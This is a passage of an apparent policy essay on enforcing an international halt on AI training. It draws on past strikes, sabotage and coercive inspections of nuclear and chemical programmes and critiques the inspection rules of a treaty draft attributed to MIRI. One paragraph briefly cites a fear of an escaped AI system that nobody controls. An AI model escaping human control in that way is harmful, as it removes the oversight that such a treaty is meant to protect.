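Syria was also an unusually easy target. It had one essential building and one foreign supplier, and a civil war that began in 2011 left its government little chance to start again. Syria had hidden the Al-Kibar reactor from the beginning, so the case does not show a strike driving work into hiding. A government that wants a bomb has strong reason to hide a reactor from inspectors, though critics of force could argue that Syria had also learned from Israel's bombing of Osirak, a declared reactor.

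### Stuxnet and the sabotage of Natanz

In 2009 and 2010 the Stuxnet worm changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, while showing the plant's operators normal readings. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, but its stock of enriched uranium kept growing, and by late 2013 it had installed around 19,000.

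Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme only slightly, and the method was hard to repeat once security researchers had exposed it. Supporters of sabotage can still say that it killed nobody, started no war and allowed some time for the talks that led to a 2015 agreement limiting Iran's enrichment. Later sabotage had a worse result. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and announced two days later that it would enrich uranium to 60% for the first time. It may have wanted the bargaining power anyway, but the sabotage gave it an occasion to announce the increase.

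Iran also offers evidence about the effect of threats without strikes. In 2009 it admitted to building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, after Western intelligence agencies had found it. Iran told inspectors that it had created the site as a backup because of growing threats of military attack. If that was true, threats drove part of the programme underground years before anyone bombed it. But Iran had also kept Natanz secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, so it might have hidden Fordow even without the threats.

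### The strikes on Iran from June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material, including Fordow and two plants at Natanz. The IAEA and American intelligence judged that Fordow could no longer operate, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran*. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that the strikes also destroyed Iran's facilities for working uranium metal at Isfahan.

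The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, the agency and Western governments believed in February 2026 that most of it had survived. Much of it had been in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran also had eight days after Israel's first strikes to move uranium out of Fordow before the United States attacked the site, though outsiders do not know whether it did.

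The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended the deal in November, on the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding a full account of the uranium. In February 2026 Iran wrote that past attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

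American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* found no indication that Iran had restarted its most sensitive nuclear work, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said on 2 March that he saw no structured programme to make weapons. The day before the attack, Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported regular, unexplained work at bombed enrichment plants. With the inspectors gone, outsiders could not tell repairs from cleanup. Debs and Monteiro's model predicts attacks under this kind of uncertainty.

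The new strikes damaged the entrances to the Natanz plant and a heavy-water plant. They also destroyed at least six sites linked to bomb design and production, according to The Algemeiner's *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, and restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports a ceasefire on 8 April, a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June, and a missed deadline of 17 August for a nuclear agreement. In September the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran hit American targets in Jordan, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

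That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. By November inspectors had still visited only the Bushehr power station, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Just before the 2025 war, Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to see it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. The agency admits that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said in November that Iran would not give up "a single atom" of its enriched uranium, as RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reported. In early December Iran's foreign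 minister said the country was ready either to negotiate or to fight.

The strikes wrecked the plants that had made nearly all of Iran's enriched uranium, and CSIS saw no significant effort to restore the key sites. Grossi, quoted by Michigan Public (2026), said in March that the most advanced parts of the programme had been "knocked down", but added that there was much more. But inspectors knew in early June 2025 how much uranium enriched to 60% Iran had, and they have not been able to check any of it since.

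The strikes did not cause all of that loss. Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021. In a joint statement (UK government, 2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany say that no technical or safety problem is keeping inspectors away now. Iran could therefore let them in. But a government that expects more bombing has a reason to keep its uranium's location secret.

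### When states strike, and whether it works

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested which conditions made this more likely. Fear of retaliation or condemnation did not seem to hold attackers back. Countries were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they felt more threatened, and a history of violent conflict between the two countries was a strong predictor. They estimated the effect of that history at 2.845 (standard error 1.006). If past conflict made no difference, chance would produce a result that strong about once in 200 tries. Another team reran the analysis and got the same figures.

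Individual leaders have described their reasoning differently. Fuhrmann notes that India held back from bombing a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared international condemnation, and the United States did not attack North Korea's reactors in 1994 partly because of the toll a war would have taken. Fear of the consequences may stop some attacks without explaining the overall pattern of attacks.

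Yudkowsky wants an AI halt to be enforced with force that applies equally to everyone, but countries have bombed the nuclear sites of enemies and left others alone. Israel never attacked Algeria's reactors, although Algeria may have wanted a bomb, and Fuhrmann thinks this is partly because the two countries had not fought a major war. In his survey, every country bombed before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic. If the enforcers of a halt behaved the same way, they would find it much easier to bomb an old enemy than an ally that had broken the same limit.

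Whether strikes delay a bomb depends on when they come. Of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, those in peacetime seem to have caused modest delays. Those in wartime did less, because bombs often missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The most useful strikes came long before the target was close to a bomb, when the attacker had the weakest case under international law. Enforcers of a halt that forbids training far below the level of superintelligence would likewise be striking early, with a weak legal case.

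In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that already makes its own nuclear fuel has experts, money and careers invested in the programme, and can rebuild faster. She warned that an attack could hasten an Iranian bomb. No such bomb had appeared by December 2026, 18 months after the June 2025 strikes, but that is a short time in which to judge her warning, since Iraq needed a decade to get close to a bomb.

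Supporters of force can point to a simpler pattern. Iraq, Syria and Iran all suffered peacetime attacks, and none is known to have built a bomb. Other governments considered attacking the programmes of China, Israel, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea but held back, and all five built one. This is weaker evidence than it would be if attackers had chosen their targets at random, because they tended to attack where they expected to succeed and thought the consequences would be tolerable. Some of the countries they spared were harder to stop or more dangerous to fight, and might have built a bomb even after a raid.

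### Programmes that never began

Fuhrmann and Kreps's data cannot show whether the prospect of attack has persuaded any government not to start a weapons programme, because their cases begin with a facility that somebody wanted to destroy.

Threats of force do not deter every government. Israeli agents blew up parts for Iraq's reactors in France in 1979, and Iraq continued its programme. Syria began building its al-Kibar reactor after Israel had destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. But both governments had already decided that a bomb was worth some risk, and these cases would not include more cautious governments that threats had deterred from starting a programme.

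Supporters of force often cite Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq. But Libya had sought relief from sanctions for years, and inspectors had just exposed its secret supply network by finding centrifuge parts on a ship. Fear may have sped up a decision that Libya already had other reasons to make. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, which gave later governments a reason to doubt that disarming would keep them safe.

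A fair test would compare countries that were able to build a bomb and faced an enemy who could destroy the work with equally able countries that faced no such enemy. Even then, researchers would have trouble isolating the deterrent effect of the threat, since a dangerous enemy is also one of the main reasons to want a bomb. The effect of threats on AI might be easier to see because companies build large data centres for commercial reasons. Researchers could look at whether companies built fewer, or moved them underground, after a coalition announced its threat.

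### Chips, reactors and uranium as targets

AI hardware resembles a reactor in some ways and a stock of uranium in others. The table compares them with the trained model that the hardware produces.

| | Reactor | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving it before a strike | Impossible | A few vehicles | About ten lorries for 10,000 chips | A hard drive or a network cable |
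| What gives it away | A large building and its cooling system | Radioactive traces, but little else in storage | Power use and heat, only while running | Almost nothing |
| How the owner replaces it | Years of construction, often with foreign help | Months or years of enrichment | Purchase or smuggling, since few firms can make them | Copying the file |

A working cluster is easier to find than Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium, which, stored as a solid compound, would take up about 130 litres, roughly a bathtub. But a government that expects an attack can switch its chips off and drive them away. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so servers holding 10,000 chips would weigh about 160 tonnes. Stored chips are as hard to detect as stored uranium, and they leave no radioactive dust for inspectors to find. Inspectors found traces of uranium at Syria's bombed site months after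 it had been bulldozed.

Buildings are also easier to replace than reactors. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. An attack that wrecked only the power supply and cooling would probably delay a rich government by months. To cause a longer delay, the attackers would have to destroy the chips and then stop the owner from getting more.

After the raid on Osirak, France never rebuilt the reactor, and without a supplier Iraq had to find another route. An attack on a country that cannot make advanced chips could have the same effect if the few companies that produce them refused to sell to it. Reiter's objection would apply here too, because an embargo that tight might have stopped the project without a bombing. Iraq also got around its supply problems in the 1980s by buying centrifuge technology from West Germany.

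A country with its own chip factories would be closer to Iran, which makes its own centrifuges. Enforcers might have to strike it repeatedly, as the Allies did when they were already at war with Germany and wanted to stop a single Norwegian plant from supplying heavy water for German nuclear research. A commando raid failed in 1942. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs but held up production for only a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany.

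### What is left after the building is gone

The bombing of Iran wrecked most of its known centrifuges for enriching uranium but apparently missed most of the uranium. Enriching uranium to 60% takes well over nine-tenths of the work needed to make it bomb-grade, so a small hidden plant could do the rest.

A partly trained model presents the same problem, because developers can keep a saved copy in another city. Suppose a government starts a run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 chips, which would take about nine and a half months, and enforcers destroy the site after seven and a half. The strike would still delay the run, but a hidden site with 1,000 chips could finish it from the saved copy in about 20 months, rather than the roughly eight years it would need to start again.

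Strikes after training ends could keep the owner from training a successor or running millions of copies at once, but they would not remove the model. Enforcers would therefore gain most by attacking early in a training run, when they have had the least time to confirm what is happening.

A government that surrenders its uranium can also show that it has handed over all of it, because inspectors can weigh the material and compare the total with their records. If Iran ever lets inspectors back in, they will know to look for 440.9 kilograms. Inspectors have no similar way to check for remaining copies of an AI model, so even a government that surrendered every copy might not persuade the enforcers to stop bombing.

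## Inspections backed by the threat of force

The raids on Iraq and Iran destroyed buildings but left outsiders knowing less about what remained. A coalition that suspects a hidden data centre can instead threaten to destroy it unless the host government lets inspectors in. This is a coercive inspection, which the host accepts because refusing would bring an attack. An honest government can end the crisis by admitting the inspectors, and the coalition does not have to take anyone's word for what the site contains.

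### The Carnegie plan for Iraq

In the summer of 2002, UN inspectors had been out of Iraq for more than three years, and Washington was debating whether to live with whatever weapons Saddam Hussein had or to overthrow him. The Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq* (2002), a set of papers from an American think tank, proposed a middle course. Jessica Mathews, its president, wrote the main paper. The other contributors included Charles Boyd, a retired air force general, and Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who had run most of the UN inspections from 1991 to 1997.

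The Security Council would create an Inspections Implementation Force, mostly American but with soldiers from as many countries as possible. Boyd suggested stationing an armoured cavalry regiment on Jordan's border with Iraq, one or two air-mobile brigades in eastern Turkey, and at least two more brigades in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Aircraft would have to be able to stop Iraqi forces from flying or driving in two-thirds of the country for up to 24 hours. He thought this would take two to three times as many aircraft as were then patrolling Iraq's no-fly zones. The force would also need riot-control units, because supposedly spontaneous crowds tended to gather at sites the inspectors wanted to see.

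The civilian chief inspector would choose the sites and decide whether soldiers came along. Boyd expected many visits, perhaps most, to need few soldiers or none. At a site Iraq valued highly, Iraqi units nearby would have to stay still, and if they moved, the force could attack them and the bases they came from. The chief inspector could also pull his people out and call for aircraft to destroy the site. A major incident or a pattern of obstruction would lead to a full invasion.

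Mathews wanted such a large threat because she thought Saddam cared most about staying in power. She wrote that he would never give up his weapons willingly, but would do it if he was convinced that the alternative was his own destruction. She did not think sanctions, negotiations or occasional air strikes would restore effective inspections.

The plan also required the United States to promise not to invade on its own for as long as the inspections were working. If Iraq did not believe this promise, Mathews warned, it would have no reason to comply and would want to keep any weapons it had for the coming war. Boyd wanted a force small and international enough not to look like an invasion force, but equipped to become one quickly. This is a clear case of the assurance dilemma, because an Iraqi general looking at the brigades in Kuwait could not have known whether they were there to back the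 inspections or to invade.

### UNSCOM and the bombing of 1998

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and said sanctions would stay in place until it did. The IAEA oversaw nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest. Iraq resisted from the start. In June 1991 soldiers fired warning shots at inspectors who were photographing lorries carrying uranium-enrichment equipment. That September, Iraqi officials held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop it from taking documents about the bomb programme.

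The inspectors still achieved a great deal. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of about 690 tonnes of chemical agents, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had filled weapons with germs. Between 1993 and 1998, UNSCOM also uncovered secret dealings between Iraq and more than 500 companies in over 40 countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Ekeus told a Carnegie Endowment briefing (2003) that the inspections of those years had been fundamentally successful.

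Mathews thought the inspections' success depended on agreement among the great powers, which Iraqi diplomats managed to break up from about 1997. In 1998 Iraq first restricted the inspections and then stopped cooperating. In November it gave in while American bombers were in the air, and President Clinton called them back. A month later UNSCOM reported that Iraq was obstructing it again. The inspectors left, and on 16 December the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air strikes on about a hundred targets. UN weapons inspectors did not return under the Security Council's disarmament orders until November 2002.

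Scher and colleagues cite Desert Fox as a precedent for the Protective Actions in their draft. The precedent is discouraging because the strikes punished Iraq for obstructing inspectors and were followed by nearly four years without inspections. The episode in November is better evidence that threats work, because Iraq yielded when it could see that strikes were coming, though only for a few weeks.

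### Open doors, then a war

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm and warned of "serious consequences" if it did not. Inspectors from UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, began work in Iraq later that month while American and British troops gathered nearby. Cirincione, Mathews and colleagues wrote early in 2003 that the resolution and American policy now contained the core of the Carnegie plan. But the inspectors had no military force of their own, and the United States had not pledged to delay military action while they worked.

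The threat of force got inspectors into more than 400 sites, including presidential palaces that Iraq had tried to keep closed in the 1990s. Ekeus said in February that the Iraqis had not yet seriously obstructed the inspectors. In March, Iraq began destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles because they could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. On 7 March the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

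Ten days later President Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country. No inspection result could have met that demand. The invasion began on 20 March. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched for more than a year and found no active weapons programme. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, although Saddam hoped to start again once sanctions were gone.

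The Bush administration argued, with some grounds, that Iraq had never fully cooperated. In January 2003 UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, said that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and he pointed to an Iraqi document that left about 6,500 chemical bombs unaccounted for. But Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991, without witnesses or convincing records, so it could not prove that they were gone. A government that scrapped AI chips without witnesses would also be unable to account for them, even if it opened every building in the country to inspectors.

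The troops waiting in the Gulf also created pressure to invade. Keeping well over 200,000 of them there through the summer would have been expensive, and bringing them home with Saddam still in power would have looked like a retreat. Mathews had opposed any deadline for the inspections because Iraq could then stall until it passed. Boyd had allowed up to two years for disarmament, but the inspectors got less than four months.

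The enforcers of an AI halt might not need to keep an army on anyone's border, because bombers and long-range missiles can threaten a building for years. A leader who refused to open a data centre to inspectors would risk losing only the data centre, whereas Saddam Hussein risked losing his government. The leader would therefore have less reason to suspect that the inspection was a prelude to his overthrow, but he might also decide that refusing was worth the risk to the building.

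### What Libya got for disarming

Libya's disarmament shows that a promise may not last. Libyan officials approached British intelligence in March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq. American and British negotiators let Gaddafi understand that they wanted Libya to change its policies and would not insist on a change of government. Gaddafi announced the disarmament publicly that December, and a month later the United States flew about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment to Tennessee. Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

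In 2011, after Gaddafi's forces attacked protesters, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and the air campaign that followed helped rebels overthrow him. Soon after the bombing started that March, North Korea's foreign ministry said the Americans had used talk of security guarantees to coax Libya into disarming and had then attacked it.

NATO did not go to war over the weapons Libya had given up. Much of the centrifuge equipment was still in its crates in 2003, so keeping it might not have saved Gaddafi. But the case shows how narrow this kind of assurance is. A coalition can promise not to bomb a country over AI projects it does not have, but it can't promise to stand by during a massacre, and it probably shouldn't. A dictator who wants protection from all foreign intervention will find that promise inadequate. The coalition's best argument to him is that a secret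 training run offers little protection, because an unfinished model would deter nobody.

### A right that nobody has used

Syria in 2013 is a stronger case for threats. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, the United States prepared to bomb, but held off when Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international mission removed within a year. But Syria also kept some back, and investigators found that it used sarin again in 2017.

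Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member with evidence that another member is cheating can request a challenge inspection, in which inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the suspected site at short notice. Members may not refuse one, whatever the site, according to OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*. Under the convention's *Article IX*, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

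The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the host at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team lands, then up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. Part of that time is for negotiating the site's boundary.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty came into force in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have made many accusations. The United States accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. After the poisoning of Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 members sent Russia a formal letter. Russia's reply was 235 pages long, RFE/RL reported.

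In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead. OPCW inspectors had found no sign of banned work a few months earlier at one of the three sites, a research centre at Barzah.

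Governments have understandable reasons not to demand an inspection. A request may reveal what their spies know and prompt a request in return. A small quantity of chemicals can disappear in four days, and a clean report would then clear a guilty country and embarrass its accuser. Members have preferred to ask the OPCW for one-off missions, which it has carried out in Syria, Malaysia, Britain and elsewhere. Many are unprepared for a demanded inspection, and by May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not named the places where inspectors could enter the country. The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, but there is little evidence either way because no member has used it.

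### Article X of MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues modelled their own challenge inspections on the convention's, but they changed the rule about who can stop one.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Article X of MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop an inspection | Three-quarters of the Executive Council, with accuser and accused excluded | Any single member of the Executive Council, which at first means the United States or China |
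| When inspectors get in | Within 108 hours of reaching the country | Within 24 hours of the Council's call |
| Who inspects | OPCW inspectors, none of them from the accusing or accused country | People whom both countries have approved |
| Watching the exits | Inspectors may check departing vehicles, except private cars | Officials from a member country may search people and vehicles |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in any one country, unless the Council agrees to change it |

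Before an inspection, Article X requires "credible information" about dangerous AI work and then the consensus of the Council. The United States could therefore block an inspection in Texas, China could block one in Guizhou, and either could block one in a friendly country. The 24 hours start only after the Council decides, and the draft sets no time limit for the decision, so a Council member could also delay an inspection without openly refusing it.

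A member would therefore need both American and Chinese consent to inspect a building, but Article XII would let it bomb the building without anyone's consent. A treaty that calls force a last resort should make inspecting easier than attacking, and a government blocked from inspecting might feel pushed to attack. The drafters could fix this by adopting the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, which bars the accuser and the accused from voting on whether to block an inspection. If one member of a two-member Council accused the other, neither could vote and the inspection would go ahead.

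It is doubtful either country would accept that. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection he thought would threaten national security, even though the convention doesn't allow members to refuse inspections.

The limit of 20 inspections a year protects countries from harassment, but somebody has to narrow the search before inspectors visit. If spies had reduced the possible sites to 30 buildings, 20 visits would have a 67% chance of including the right one, just short of the 69% needed to deter cheating in the worked model. With 100 possible buildings, the chance would be 20%. Information from defectors and satellites would therefore matter more than the number of visits.

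Inspections also depend on reliable funding. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American dues, and might have to pause its work destroying banned munitions in Syria. The United States and China would at first provide the entire regular budget of MIRI's proposed inspectorate, so either could cripple inspections by withholding its contribution, without casting a veto.

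### From suspicion to ultimatum

Suppose satellites spot new cooling equipment beside a disused aluminium smelter in a mid-sized country that has joined the halt. The heat suggests about 10,000 chips, none of them registered. Another member complains under the draft's dispute procedure. The host replies on the last of the five days allowed and says the site mines cryptocurrency. The accuser does not believe it and asks for an inspection.

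If the Council agrees within a day, the host has to admit inspectors by the seventh day. By then its chips could have completed two runs above the 10²⁴ cap, but less than 3% of a run of 10²⁶ operations, so the coalition can accept a week's delay. With 100,000 chips, the host could complete about a quarter of the larger run in that week.

The United States or China could end the procedure on the sixth day, perhaps because the host is an ally or because the evidence looks thin. The accuser could then impose sanctions, keep spying or attack alone. Few governments would bomb a country after a superpower had blocked even an inspection, so the smelter would probably keep running.

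If both agree but the host refuses, the refusal is not in itself a ground for attack. Article XII permits force only against work that violates certain articles, and Article X is not one of them. The coalition would have to argue that the refusal was evidence of a forbidden project. The Council could also rule that the refusal broke the agreement and recommend force, but that would take another unanimous decision. The Carnegie plan was clearer, because obstruction itself released the United States from its pledge not to invade.

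An ultimatum could make up for some of this vagueness. The coalition would name the smelter and tell the host to cut its power within hours. Satellites could check for compliance by watching the heat fade. Cutting the power would stop the training, so the host couldn't get closer to finishing while diplomats talked. The coalition would then set a deadline of a few days for admitting inspectors, and watch the roads so that nobody could drive the chips away.

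The coalition would also have to say what the host would get for complying. If the inspectors found no forbidden chips, the coalition would announce that publicly and withdraw the threat. It would also withdraw the threat if they found some and the host gave them up, and it would make no new demands about the country's government or its other weapons. Saddam Hussein had no such offer in March 2003. If the host did not comply by the deadline, which would also give the staff time to leave, the coalition would destroy the site.

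A country outside the agreement has no duty under Article X to admit inspectors, so the coalition would have to start with the ultimatum or negotiate access some other way.

### What inspectors could learn, and what hosts would fear

Under the rules for chemical weapons inspections, a host may cover its computers and log them off to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. This hardly hinders inspectors at a chemical plant, who can still wipe surfaces and test for banned substances. The same rule would hinder inspectors at a data centre much more, because the computers are what they need to inspect.

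Even with the computers switched off, inspectors could count the chips, read serial numbers, check the electricity meter and trace the cables for the very fast links between chips that large training runs need. This would prove that an undeclared cluster existed, which already breaks the agreement, but it would not show what the chips had been computing. The operators could also have sent the model elsewhere, since a one-terabyte file takes less than 15 minutes to transfer over a ten-gigabit line and Article X provides only for searching people and vehicles.

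To find out what had been running, inspectors would need the logs, the code and any saved copies of the model. For declared runs above 10²² operations, Scher and colleagues would already give the technical body supervised access to all the code and training data, and copies of the model on request. Inspectors could not take storage devices out of the building, but a good idea for training a model may fit into a sentence or two, and an expert who reads it will remember it. Under a halt, such a leak would be worse than ordinary industrial espionage because it would spread the methods the halt is meant to contain.

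Some data centres also hold military or intelligence files. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter monitoring at sensitive sites but concede that other countries might think this unfair. Remote monitoring could reduce the need for inspectors to visit, but Scher and colleagues don't trust today's technology to resist tampering by a chip's owner. They cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop.

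Iraq's experience gives countries that host inspectors reason to worry about spying. Ekeus wrote in the Carnegie Endowment papers that UNSCOM began using listening equipment inside Iraq in 1996 to catch officials moving hidden material. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's access to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. Mathews warned that nothing would divide the Security Council faster than using the inspectors' access for purposes unrelated to their job.

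Inspectors need help from intelligence agencies, though. More than 30 governments gave UNSCOM intelligence, and Ekeus called such help indispensable. He added that agencies expect feedback on how useful their information was. MIRI's draft would tie inspections more closely to intelligence gathering. Inspectors are supposed to report only what is relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. A third country would have to assume that both would study the layout of a building they might later bomb.

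Fear of spying also makes a refusal harder to interpret. Suppose the enforcers think there is a 20% chance that a country is cheating, and that 90% of cheating governments would turn inspectors away. If only 2% of honest governments would also refuse, a refusal should raise the enforcers' estimate that the country is cheating to 92%. If half of honest governments would refuse because they expect inspectors to steal their secrets, the estimate should rise only to 31%. With the payoffs used earlier for inspections that find nothing, the enforcers would bomb in both cases, but in the second case they would hit an honest country about 70% of the time. If inspectors came from neutral countries and reported only whether a site was within the limits, honest governments would have less reason to refuse, so a refusal would be much stronger evidence of cheating.

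## Major powers that refuse to join

A country that never joined the halt has no obligation to admit the halt's inspectors, and if it has nuclear weapons, it can answer an ultimatum about a data centre with a threat of its own. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. MIRI's plan starts with two of them, the United States and China, and any of the other seven could refuse to join. North Korea would face both superpowers and would have to steal or smuggle its chips, but Russia could destroy either superpower. If the United States or China refused to join, or joined and then left, nobody could safely force it to halt its AI development.

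### North Korea against two superpowers

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear weapon if the United States and China bombed a North Korean data centre full of stolen chips. He reasons that a nuclear response would end badly for North Korea and that its leaders probably know it. He would want the strike even if he were wrong about their response, because he does not think sane governments would let fear of one country's bombs undo an arrangement that protects all life on Earth.

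Recent wars give some support to the view that a nuclear power may not go nuclear over a conventional attack. In May 2025 India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, and the next month Ukraine used smuggled drones to destroy Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Neither Pakistan nor Russia used nuclear weapons in response. A leader who did so over the loss of a building would risk retaliation that could destroy his country.

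But a law that North Korea passed in 2022 allows nuclear strikes in response to an attack on the country's leaders or important strategic sites, or when such an attack seems imminent. A data centre that Kim Jong Un valued enough to defy both superpowers could well count as strategic. Kim could also retaliate with conventional weapons, because North Korean artillery and missiles can reach Seoul, and South Koreans would suffer for a decision made in Washington and Beijing. Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty in 2024, so North Korea is as easy a case as Yudkowsky suggests only if Russia joins the halt or stays out of the fight.

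The risk of a strike depends heavily on which country is struck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike on North Korea has a 5% chance of provoking a nuclear response that kills 10 million people, or 500,000 expected deaths. On a simple count of lives, the strike is worth making if it removes more than a 1-in-16,000 chance that the data centre ends up killing all 8.2 billion people alive. If a strike on Russia had a 20% chance of starting a war that kills 2 billion, it would have to remove a chance of about 5%. By this count, someone who put the danger from one rogue data centre at 1% would strike North Korea but not Russia.

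### What nuclear weapons would still protect

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even superintelligence would probably not free nuclear powers from their vulnerability to one another. A country could escape it only by destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack or by intercepting nearly all of them. The attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden store at once. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, because nobody can rehearse such an attack against the real target. Defences would face decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. An enemy that couldn't get its missiles through might smuggle in small nuclear bombs, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

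Fearon also uses North Korea as an example. The United States has thousands more warheads and a vastly larger economy, yet it can't safely invade North Korea and has not been able to make it give up its bombs. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, an intense conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome.

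Kim would probably risk more than anyone to stay in power. He might not risk as much to keep one building, especially against governments that believed the building could kill everyone. On Fearon's logic, the threat could work against North Korea if the coalition limited it to the site and Kim believed that the bombing would stop there. A major power whose leaders expected superintelligence to determine the course of the next century would risk far more to keep such a site.

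Fearon's argument also weakens one motive for attacking. If nuclear weapons continue to protect their owners, a country that reached superintelligence first still could not conquer the United States or China. The fear of domination behind MAIM would be largely mistaken, and governments could let a holdout pull ahead without attacking it. But leaders would have to believe this, and Mueller, in the same volume, thinks their beliefs about AI matter more to stability than what it can actually do.

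Yudkowsky instead fears an AI system that nobody controls. The threat of retaliation restrains governments because they have cities to lose, but an escaped AI system would have none. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI that acts for itself. He writes that if AI could do anything physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. He offers this as a reason not to base arguments on the assumption that AI's powers are unlimited, whereas Yudkowsky's position is close to that policy.

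### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission with an American plan for a treaty that would punish even great powers for breaking it. Permanent members of the Security Council could not veto the punishment. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

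Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, and the veto would stay. In December the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

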